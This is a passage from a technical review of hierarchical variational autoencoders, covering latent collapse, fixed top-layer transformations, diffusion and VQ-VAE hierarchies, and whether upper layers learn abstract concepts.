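| MNIST | 34.4% | 41.9% | 78.27 | 76.62 |
| Omniglot | 50.4% | 60.5% | 88.14 | 86.11 |
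| CIFAR-10 | 7.1% | 10.8% | 3.28 | 3.26 |

The context accounts for only part of the increase in active units. The DCT-VAE had 69 more active units than the plain network on MNIST, where the context has 36, and about 3,800 more on CIFAR-10, where the context has 108.

Some of the other new active units may be collapsed units that vary only with the context. Kuzina and Tomczak present this as an advantage because even a collapsed layer then contains information about the image, but that information is already in the context. Collapsed units add nothing to the mean KL per unit, which rose by 13% on MNIST, 4% on Omniglot and 8% on CIFAR-10. They don't report the context's share of that KL separately, so the change in the other layers is uncertain.

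The top layer became more informative. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions from the context alone had a structural similarity to the original of more than 0.8, while the plain network needed about its top ten layers to reach that score. In another test, 24 photographs were cut into small patches, and each patch was rebuilt from the context. For the same reconstruction error, the context needed, in theory, fewer bits per pixel than JPEG or the plain network's top two layers.

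The choice of f also affected the likelihood. When the context was a shrunken copy of the image instead of DCT coefficients, the score was 77.52 nats on MNIST and 87.69 on Omniglot, still better than with no context. Shrinking the image less made the scores much worse, which Kuzina and Tomczak attribute to the difficulty of fitting a prior to the larger copies.

### Informative but not abstract

A blurred thumbnail contains plenty of information about a photograph without identifying anything in it. If a photograph shows a spaniel on a lawn, moving the spaniel changes the context, although the picture still shows a spaniel on grass. Replacing the spaniel with a brown cat might leave the context almost the same. The original hope was that training would discover a useful summary for the top layer, but here the designers choose the summary in advance.

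The guarantee against collapse would also hold for a much worse choice of f, such as one that copies a single pixel from the corner of the image. So when a top layer is informative by construction, its being informative is not evidence of abstraction.

The fixed layer also left most of the hierarchy idle. About 58% of the latents on MNIST and 89% on CIFAR-10 were still inactive.

### What the later model changed

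*Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior*, published a year later by the same two researchers, keeps the cropped DCT but adds Gaussian noise to the coefficients instead of rounding them. It calls the noisy coefficients a pseudoinput, after the artificial inputs of the original VampPrior. The priors of all the layers depend on this pseudoinput, which a diffusion model again learns to generate.

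The guarantee is weaker because the model learns how much noise to add, and with enough noise the pseudoinput would carry no information about the image. In practice, the pseudoinput still determined the general appearance of the generated images, and the lower layers added detail.

The larger change was in the decoder. With the usual deterministic path to the decoder, the researchers saw that some layers still went unused. The new decoder reads the sum of the samples from all L layers, divided by √L. They call this latent aggregation and tested it by removing it from otherwise identical models:

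| Dataset | Active units, no aggregation | Active units, with aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33.2% | 91.5% |
| Omniglot | 71.3% | 93.4% |

Both versions had the fixed transformation at the top. On MNIST, the version without aggregation used about as many of its units as the 2023 network with no context. Most of the increase on that dataset therefore came from aggregation rather than from the fixed top layer.

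It probably works because an idle unit now does harm by adding random noise directly to the sum, where the decoder cannot separate it from the other samples. Training can reduce this harm by putting information into the unit or by narrowing the unit's prior so that it adds less noise. If the narrowed prior also varies with the layers above, the unit counts as active without adding information, so 91.5% may overstate how much of the hierarchy is useful.

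Likelihoods did not consistently improve with more active units. Adding pseudoinputs improved the score from 78.85 to 77.10 nats on MNIST and from 89.52 to 89.07 on Omniglot, but the DCT-VAE had done better on both datasets with far fewer active units. On CIFAR-10, the later model was much better, at 2.73 bits per dimension against the DCT-VAE's 3.26, with a similar number of parameters. The two models also differed in architecture and training, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of active units.

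The researchers also tried learning the linear transformation instead of fixing it. Only one of four training runs produced pseudoinputs that looked like the data. In other runs, a single pseudoinput produced completely different images, which suggests that the lower layers were largely ignoring it. This is the best evidence that fixing the transformation matters, because the old problem returned when the transformation was learned.

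### Diffusion models as hierarchies with a fixed encoder

The diffusion model that generates the context is itself a hierarchical VAE. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) describes diffusion models as Markov hierarchies with three restrictions: every latent is the same size as the data, the encoder is a fixed linear Gaussian process, and the top latent follows a standard Gaussian.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 layers. Starting from the image, each step of their encoder shrinks the values slightly and adds noise:

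q(zt | zt−1) = N( √(1 − βt) zt−1, βt ),

where z0 is the image and βt rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. The steps combine into

zt = √at x + √(1 − at) × noise,

where at is the product of all the factors 1 − β up to step t. By the top layer, at has fallen to about 0.00004. A pixel with a value of 1 then contributes only 0.006, alongside noise with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. Ho and colleagues put the top layer's KL at about 0.00001 bits per dimension, which is 0.03 bits for a whole CIFAR-10 image. By the usual definition, that layer has collapsed.

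At each remaining layer, the generative model must learn to predict the slightly cleaner zt−1 from zt, and the KL term measures how far its prediction is from the encoder's distribution. The encoder has no parameters, so training cannot lower this term by making the encoder discard information. Training is also easier than in a deep ladder, because the formula gives zt directly from the image. Each training step can therefore use one randomly chosen layer, without backpropagating through a long chain of samples.

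A Markov hierarchy with bottom-up inference, which tends to leave its upper layers empty when the encoder is learned, works here with 1,000 layers. On CIFAR-10, the model of Ho and colleagues had an FID of 3.17, better than most published models at the time. (FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.)

Good images therefore do not require an informative top layer, so good samples from a hierarchical VAE are not evidence that its top layer holds concepts. Global structure still matters, but in a diffusion model it is in the middle of the stack. When Ho and colleagues froze a very noisy latent of a face and generated several images from it, the faces shared only large-scale features. With a less noisy latent, they shared everything except fine detail.

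This ordering follows from the noise. If a direction in the data has variance v, the latent zt carries

½ ln(1 + v at / (1 − at))

nats about it, assuming that the data are Gaussian. With at at 0.1, a direction with a variance of 9, such as overall brightness, still has 0.35 nats, and a fine texture with a variance of 0.1 has only 0.006. Noise hides the texture first, so generation adds it last. The designers impose this order from coarse to fine, as they do in the DCT-VAE, and the network does not have to discover it.

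Sample quality and likelihood also did not improve together. The model with an FID of 3.17 scored 3.75 bits per dimension, much worse than NVAE's 2.91. Ho and colleagues trained it on a reweighted version of the ELBO that gives less weight to the steps with the least noise. Training on the ordinary ELBO improved the likelihood slightly, to 3.70, but raised the FID to 13.51. More than half of the 3.75 bits encoded details too small to see.

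The encoder can be partly learned. *DiffEnc* (Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) computes the mean of each noisy latent with a learned function of the image and the layer, and this improved the likelihood on CIFAR-10.

### Unused layers in discrete hierarchies

Other hierarchies replace Gaussian latents with discrete codes. In a vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE, the encoder outputs a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. With a uniform prior over 512 codes, the KL at each grid position is ln 512, or 6.24 nats, whichever code the encoder selects, so making the codes independent of the image would not lower this term.

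Even so, *The challenge of realistic music generation* (2018) reports that parts of the codebook often fall out of use on difficult datasets, so a KL penalty is not the only cause of unused latents. A likely cause is that codes the encoder doesn't select receive no updates, so they fall behind as its outputs shift. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) brought almost the whole codebook into use on face images. One of their two methods did this by moving the unselected codes along with the encoder.

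Whole layers can go unused too. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) introduced a hierarchy with a coarse top grid for shapes and a finer bottom grid for texture. The decoder reads both grids, so the top has a direct path to the image. *Jukebox* (2020) applied this design to raw audio to generate music, but the top level carried little information and sometimes collapsed completely, because the information passed through the lower levels, which had more capacity. *Jukebox* therefore trained a separate autoencoder for each level, so that each had to reconstruct the audio alone. This keeps every level in use, but the levels may store much of the same information.

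*HQ-VAE* (Takida, Ikemiya and colleagues, 2024) measured each layer's perplexity, which is the exponential of the entropy of its codes and gives the effective number of codes in use. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out that counting the codes that appear can mislead, because one code may dominate. If one of 512 codes fills 90% of the positions and the others share the rest equally, every code is in use but the perplexity is only 2.6.

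On large photographs of faces, the three layers of VQ-VAE-2, from top to bottom, had perplexities of 24.6, 41.3 and 310.1 out of a possible 512. Takida and colleagues regard the top layer's low value as a sign of layer collapse. But that layer still carried some information, since a perplexity of 24.6 allows up to 3.2 nats at each of its 1,024 positions.

Their remedy is to select codes at random during training, with nearer codes more probable. The probability of a code at distance d is proportional to exp(−d² / 2s²), where the model learns s² for each layer. If two codes have squared distances of 1 and 2, the nearer one has a probability of 62% when s² is 1 and 99% when s² is 0.1. Early in training, more codes have a realistic chance of being selected, and selection becomes nearly deterministic as s² falls. The perplexities rose to 125.8, 398.7 and 441.3, and the reconstruction error fell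 by more than half.

Better use of the codes does not show that the hierarchy is necessary. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, compared one-level and two-level VQ-VAEs on ImageNet photographs. They initialized the codebooks from encoder outputs and regularly replaced codes that were no longer used. The two models then reconstructed the images about equally well, with the two-level model ahead by 0.3 to 0.5 decibels in every setting. The comparison matched the total size of the codebooks but not the number of bits in the codes. With the largest codebooks, the two-level model could store 61,440 bits per image and the one-level model 53,248, so the extra bits alone might explain the two-level model's small lead.

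## When upper layers are in use, do they carry abstract concepts?

Upper layers that are in use often determine the large-scale structure of an image, but there is little evidence that they represent concepts such as object identity. Most reports that upper layers are abstract rely on judging images by eye, or on tests that a model could pass without representing concepts. The clearest ordering from simple to complex features came from a model without stacked priors.

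### Information, structure and concepts

A positive KL divergence shows that a layer is in use, but not what it encodes. For a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn, a top layer might encode only the exact colour of one patch of grass.

A layer carries large-scale structure if it determines the layout of the whole image, such as a brown shape in the middle of a green field. The test is to resample only that layer, keep the random draws of all the others fixed, and see what changes.

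A layer carries the concept "spaniel" if it represents an animal as a spaniel regardless of pose, lighting and background. One test is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the layer's latents. But a probe can succeed by using a feature that is merely correlated with the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of spaniels and cats, and 80% of the spaniels but only 10% of the cats are on lawns. A probe could then identify the animal correctly 85% of the time from a unit that records only the lawn. Changing that unit and generating a new image would reveal the problem, because the lawn would disappear but the dog would remain. A probe also needs a comparison with the same probe on the pixels and on the lower layers, because if the label is just as easy to predict from those, the probe's success isn't evidence of anything specific to the top layer.

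### Class clusters in the ladder VAE

In 2016, Sønderby and colleagues used PCA to plot samples from each layer of their five-layer ladder VAE for MNIST, and coloured each point by its digit. The digits formed clearer clusters in each higher layer. The model learned this grouping without using the digit labels.

The plots suggest that the digit class is easier to see in the top layer, but they don't show that this layer holds more information about the class than the layers below. The top layer, z5, has 4 units and the bottom layer, z1, has 64, so a plot of the main directions shows most of z5 but perhaps only a small part of z1. In a Markov hierarchy with exact inference, z1 must carry at least as much information about the class as z5, by the data processing inequality. Sønderby and colleagues thought the more visible class structure would probably help a classifier that learns from few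 labels, but they did not train one on the layers.

Maaløe and colleagues built a classifier with BIVA in 2019 that misclassified only 0.83% of MNIST test digits after training with 100 labels. But they gave the generative model a separate variable for the class, and the classifier took the image itself as input, along with latents from below the top layer. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what the top layer had learned without labels.

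### Detecting unfamiliar images from the upper layers

If the upper layers hold concepts, they should fit unfamiliar objects badly. Maaløe and colleagues tested this with a 15-layer BIVA trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles. On the ordinary ELBO, photographs of house numbers (from a dataset called SVHN) scored 2.28 bits per dimension, better than the 3.12 of new CIFAR-10 images. They then tried a bound that relies on the upper layers:

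E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z>k)),

where z>k means all the layers above zk. The encoder supplies those layers, and the model draws the lowest k layers from its own prior. With this bound the order of the two datasets reversed.

| Layers supplied by the encoder | CIFAR-10 (bits per dimension) | House numbers (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 3.12 | 2.28 |
| Top 6 | 20.93 | 26.76 |
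| Top 4 | 35.34 | 58.82 |
| Top 2 | 79.36 | 121.04 |

Maaløe and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the upper layers capture high-level meaning. It does show that pictures regenerated from the top layers match the originals better for CIFAR-10 than for house numbers. However, storing each colour value without a model takes only 8 bits, so a score of 79 or 121 means that the model gave high probability to the wrong colour values for both datasets. The house numbers could have scored worse because of their colours or layout.

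Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, investigated why the ordinary ELBO fails. They trained one hierarchical VAE on Fashion-MNIST clothes and another on MNIST digits, then compared the features the two encoders computed from the same images. The early features correlated strongly between the two models, and the later ones less strongly. The clothing model also reconstructed digits surprisingly well. They concluded that the lowest latents learn features such as edges, which suit many datasets and dominate the likelihood.

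When the lower layers were drawn from the prior instead, the clothing model's reconstructions of digits began to look like clothes. In a BIVA trained on celebrity faces, as more of the lower layers came from the prior, a pair of sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then vanished, and a man with long hair became a woman with long hair. The upper layers kept the general look of the face but lost attributes that people would consider meaningful. They seem to have kept what was typical of the training set rather than abstract concepts.

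The upper-layer bound alone was also poor at detecting unfamiliar images. Havtorn and colleagues measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more anomalous score than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. With clothes as the familiar images and digits as the unfamiliar ones, the ordinary ELBO had an AUROC of 0.268, and the best upper-layer bound did only slightly better than chance. The averages for the two datasets differed, but the scores of individual images overlapped heavily.

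Their solution was to subtract the upper-layer bound from the ordinary ELBO, which cancels log p(x). If the encoder is accurate, what remains is roughly

E[KL(p(lower layers | upper layers) ‖ q(lower layers | upper layers, x))],

or how far the prior that the upper layers predict lies from the posterior once the model has seen the image. Suppose the upper layers predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25 for a unit in z1, and the posterior has a variance of 0.2. If the posterior mean is 0.2, as it might be for a familiar image, the score is 0.11 nats. If the mean is 1, the score is 2.51 nats.

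This raised the AUROC on clothes and digits to 0.964, and to 0.984 with a tighter estimate of the likelihood. A ten-layer BIVA reached 0.891 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Havtorn and colleagues reported results for the k that worked best on each unfamiliar dataset. The best k for the clothes was 1 in a three-layer model, so the score compared z1 with a prediction from both layers above it and did not isolate the top layer.

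The method needs upper layers that are in use, because unused layers predict the same thing for every image, and a familiar image can lie as far from that prediction as an unfamiliar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in a plain five-layer hierarchy trained on images of clothes. When only the top one or two layers were kept from the encoder, the reconstructions were almost identical and looked like T-shirts.

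To prevent this, they trained the model to reconstruct the image from every set of upper layers, and not just from the full stack. Their objective is

(1/L) Σ E[log p(x | z>k)] − total KL,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to L − 1. They also replaced the choice of a single k with a weighted combination of all of them. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, a five-layer model reached an AUROC of 0.942.

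Their tests on other datasets are more informative about concepts. All the models below had three layers, were trained on CIFAR-10, and used the same combined score.

| Unfamiliar images | Plain hierarchy | Ladder VAE | BIVA | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (LFWPeople) | 0.425 | 0.630 | 0.752 | 0.830 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.398 | 0.531 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| Flowers (Flower102) | 0.452 | 0.565 | 0.619 | 0.634 |
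| Scenes (Places365) | 0.401 | 0.562 | 0.601 | 0.633 |

The new objective helped on every dataset, which supports the idea that idle upper layers limit detection. But even the best model was not far above chance at detecting flowers, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, though the same three-layer model reached 0.926 on house numbers. Photographs of flowers and landscapes probably share more colours and textures with CIFAR-10 than house numbers do, so detecting them would require some representation of the object, which the upper layers apparently didn't provide. This may be partly because the training objective rewards a top layer for reproducing pixels, which a blurred thumbnail does well.

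More information at the top does not necessarily help either. In *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) fixed the total number of units in a three-layer hierarchy and made each layer r times the size of the one below, with r at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. On CIFAR-10, the estimated information in the top layer rose sharply with r, but detection was best at r = 0.25, where the layers had 170, 43 and 11 units from bottom to top. At r = 0.75, the top layer would have had about 55 units. Too little information was also harmful, and detection was poor at r = 0.1, where the top layer had only 2 units.

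The best ratio depended on the dataset: it was 0.5 for MNIST and 0.75 for Fashion-MNIST. Williamson and colleagues attribute the decline on CIFAR-10 to overfitting, but changing r alters all three layers at once, and they estimated the information roughly, using the ELBO in place of log p(x). The experiment still shows that a top layer can hold more information without being more useful.

### A comparison with visual cortex

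Probing is more convincing when the experimenter knows what produced each input. In *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling*, Hadi Vafaii trained a compressed version of NVAE on simulated patterns of motion across the retina. The simulation specified how the observer and an object moved in each example. Linear probes recovered these causes better from the hierarchical model than from the alternatives, and individual latents tended to correspond to individual causes. Samples from a non-hierarchical VAE left out the object.

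The hierarchical model also matched recordings from neurons in area MT, a motion-processing part of the primate visual cortex, more closely than the other models did. Vafaii concluded that both the hierarchy and probabilistic inference were important for this match.

This is the best evidence so far that a hierarchy can make the causes of an image easier to read, but it is not evidence that the top layers carry abstract concepts. The causes were quantities such as direction and speed, not categories, and the whole hierarchy had the advantage, not the top layers alone. A match with MT neurons supports the same limited conclusion, since those neurons respond to motion and not to the kind of object moving.

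### A top layer that learned global temperature

*Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) describes a climate model whose top latent appears to have a clear meaning. The model uses a two-level hierarchy for maps of surface temperature, with one global latent above 48 regional latents that each control a group of points on the map. Carbon dioxide and methane levels feed into the global latent, while soot and sulphur dioxide feed into the regional ones.

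The researchers set the top latent's predicted mean to −5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, keeping the recent climate and all other inputs the same. As the mean increased, the predicted map grew steadily warmer over much of the globe. Judged by this intervention, the top latent does represent global temperature.

But it did not discover global temperature by itself. The training objective contains an extra term,

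(μg − T)² + (μx − T)²,

where T is the true global mean temperature, μg is the predicted mean of the top latent, and μx is the average of the predicted map. This term has a weight of 1,000, compared with 1 for the KL term. The designers told the top latent what to represent, much as the designers of the DCT-VAE chose a thumbnail.

The researchers also trained a version without the part that ties the top latent to T. Over an 85-year simulation, its average temperature anomaly was 1.00, against 1.24 in the reference climate model and 1.41 in the full version. Its temperatures ranged over 4.80 units, against 2.51 in the reference and 3.27 in the full version. Supervision therefore made the long-term simulation more stable, although the unsupervised version also used a different rule for selecting simulated trajectories. The results don't show what the top latent represented without supervision,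 so they leave open whether upper layers learn abstract concepts on their own.

Two further tests show how much of the top latent's behaviour came from the design. The latent hardly responded to soot or sulphur dioxide, but it could not have responded within a single step because the network that predicts it receives no pollution data. The researchers nevertheless take the weak response as evidence that the model separates global from local causes. Raising methane, which the network does receive, slightly cooled the predicted climate instead of warming it. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of separating the effects of two gases whose levels rise and fall together.

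### When the top layer holds almost everything

The experiments of Zhao and colleagues in 2017 are the clearest evidence against automatic abstraction. They trained three-layer Markov hierarchies on MNIST and on house numbers, using KL annealing to encourage the model to use its latents. To see what each layer controlled, they wrote the random draw at each layer as

zi = μi(zi+1) + σi(zi+1) × εi,

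where εi is standard Gaussian noise. They then resampled the noise in one layer and kept the noise in the other two fixed.

Resampling the top layer changed almost everything about the image, including which digit it showed, while resampling either of the lower layers made only minor local changes. This is the reverse of the usual collapse, in which the upper layers go unused. The model still did not learn a hierarchy of features, because identity, slant and style all varied together at the top layer and none of them had an intermediate level.

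The earlier two-layer Gaussian example doesn't separate features by abstraction, whether its top layer is heavily used or empty. At w = 0.99, z1 is nearly a copy of z2, yet with exact inference the ELBO is the same as with an empty top layer.

### Can Gaussian layers express the parts of a concept?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing hierarchy partly to the Gaussian distributions between layers. A single Gaussian fits badly when the layer below an object's class has to represent several distinct forms of the object's parts. They add that the ELBO pushes the encoder's distributions towards Gaussians even when training stops short of the optimum.

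In the earlier example of a unit with clusters at −0.98 and +0.98, using a single Gaussian incurred a penalty of 0.92 nats. With many such units, training strongly favors representing the parts some other way.

An extra layer removes much of the difficulty. Suppose z3 holds the class and z2 is a standard Gaussian unit regardless of class. If z1 has a mean of −0.98 when z2 is negative and +0.98 when it is positive, every conditional distribution is Gaussian, but z1 has two clusters when averaged over z2. The sign of z2 indicates which form the part takes. The restriction therefore rules out placing the class directly above its parts, but still allows some hierarchies that represent the two in separate layers. The network from z2 to z1 must be steep near zero, however, which causes a separate problem when the encoder's estimate of z2 is uncertain.

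Diffusion models, with their 1,000 Gaussian steps, show that a deep enough stack of Gaussian layers can express complicated distributions. But they give no reason to expect abstract concepts in the top layers, because the top of a diffusion model is almost pure noise.

The other answer is to make the distributions between layers richer. In a footnote to a blog post about their paper, Zhao and colleagues name PixelVAE, a 2016 model that uses an autoregressive PixelCNN, as the one exception to the lack of clear feature hierarchies. In the paper itself, however, they describe the hierarchies such models had learned as far poorer than those of image classifiers.

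Their paper also gives a reason that doesn't depend on Gaussians. A classifier can recognise a face from an eye, a nose and a mouth without checking that they fit together. When Zhao and colleagues put the parts of a face in the wrong arrangement, a commercial Google image classifier still labelled it a face with 93% confidence. A generative model has to draw the second eye at the same size as the first and in the matching position, so its latents must encode the size and position information that features suited to classification can discard. The analogy with classifiers, which inspired much of the hope for abstract upper layers, was therefore weaker than it seemed.

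### The variational ladder autoencoder

Zhao and colleagues proposed the variational ladder autoencoder, which is not a version of the ladder VAE despite its name. Its latents z1 to zL are independent standard Gaussians, so no layer's prior depends on another layer. The hierarchy exists only in the networks that connect the latents to the image.

To generate an image, the model passes the top latent through a network and adds the others on the way down:

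- hL = fL(zL);
- hi = fi(hi+1, zi) for each lower layer;
- the image has mean f0(h1) and Gaussian noise of fixed variance.

The top latent, zL, passes through every network before it reaches the image, while z1 passes through only the last few. The encoder mirrors this arrangement by computing a series of deterministic features from the image, then inferring z1 from the shallowest features and zL from the deepest. Training uses the ordinary ELBO of a one-layer VAE.

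The design informally assumes that more abstract features need a more expressive network, both to recognise and to generate them. If so, a shallow path can handle stroke width but not digit identity, so identity has to go into a deeper latent.

On MNIST, they used three layers with two units each, systematically varied the two units of one layer, and sampled the other layers at random. On images of house numbers and celebrity faces, they used four layers and resampled one layer at a time. They describe what each layer controlled as follows.

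| Layer | MNIST digits | House numbers | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | Stroke width | Colour scheme | Ambient colour |
| z2 | Digit width and tilt | Shape of the same digit | Skin and hair colour |
| z3 | Mostly digit identity | Digit identity | Face identity |
| z4 | (none) | General structure | Pose and general structure |

This ordering is much clearer than the one their stacked model produced on the same digits and house numbers, but it does not quite match what people mean by abstraction. On house numbers and faces, the top layer held the general arrangement of the image, and identity was one layer below. If abstraction meant independence from pose and layout, identity should have been above them. The ordering seems to follow how complicated a change to the image is, as the design assumption would predict.

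The separation was also incomplete. Real 1s tend to be narrow and 0s wide, but the model's prior treats width and identity as independent. To generate digits in realistic proportions, the model has to produce more 0s than 1s when z2 specifies a wide digit, whatever the distribution of z3. Changing the width therefore changes identity too. A stacked prior could express the same correlation directly by letting the distribution of widths depend on the digit.

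### Does the architecture create the ordering?

The variational ladder autoencoder can separate features by complexity without stacked priors, while the three-layer Markov model can fail to separate them even with stacked priors. This suggests that the separation depends more on the depth at which a latent enters the network than on the form of its prior.

The comparison was not controlled, because the two models differed in their networks as well as their priors. Zhao and colleagues also judged all the features by eye. The stacked model did not use ladder inference, which had given Sønderby and colleagues their class clusters. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version with a flat prior and every latent entering at the same depth, which would have isolated the effect of depth.

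The small latent layers may partly explain why, on MNIST, the top layer encoded digit identity and left stroke width to z1. The top latent passes through the whole network, so it could control stroke width as easily as z1 does. But it had only two units, and encoding identity probably used all of their capacity. The objective would not prevent a larger top layer from encoding the simple features too.

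The same explanation may apply to the successful deep hierarchies. BIVA, NVAE and Child's networks have learned priors, but they also add their latents at different depths. In NVAE and Child's networks, the upper latents also lie on coarser grids. A latent on a 1 × 1 grid has no position, so it is suited to affecting the whole image. The architecture could be much of the reason that the coarse layers of Child's network determine the global features of a face, and the learned priors may mainly improve the likelihood.

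### Likelihood does not identify meaningful latents

A more general objection is that any model trained on likelihood alone is scored on which images it generates and how often, but not on how it divides information among its latents.

Suppose one latent a controls a digit's identity and another, b, controls its tilt, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Replace them with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

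These are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first reverses the change will generate the same images with the same probabilities, but each latent now mixes identity with tilt. If the encoder gives a and b equal variances for every image, the KL term and the ELBO also stay the same. If the variances differ, the ELBO favours the original pair, for the same reason as in the linear VAE. It favours latents with independent posteriors, which need not be the ones that people find meaningful.

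Layers can also swap what they encode if the networks are flexible enough. For example, z1 could encode a digit's identity and z2 its tilt without lowering the likelihood. The variational ladder autoencoder limits such swaps because its shallow path may be unable to draw different digits. That restriction produces its ordering, just as the extra loss term gives the climate model's top latent its meaning.

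Likelihood scores are also too coarse to show whether a model has represented the class. If a model already fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, adding the image's class label would save at most 3.3 bits per image, or about 0.001 bits per dimension. When Maaløe and colleagues trained the same 15-layer BIVA three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.013 bits per dimension, about twelve times as much. A weaker model could gain more from a class variable, because an object's class affects many distant parts of the image. But latents that track shapes, colours and layouts could provide the same gain, and none of these has to correspond to a class.
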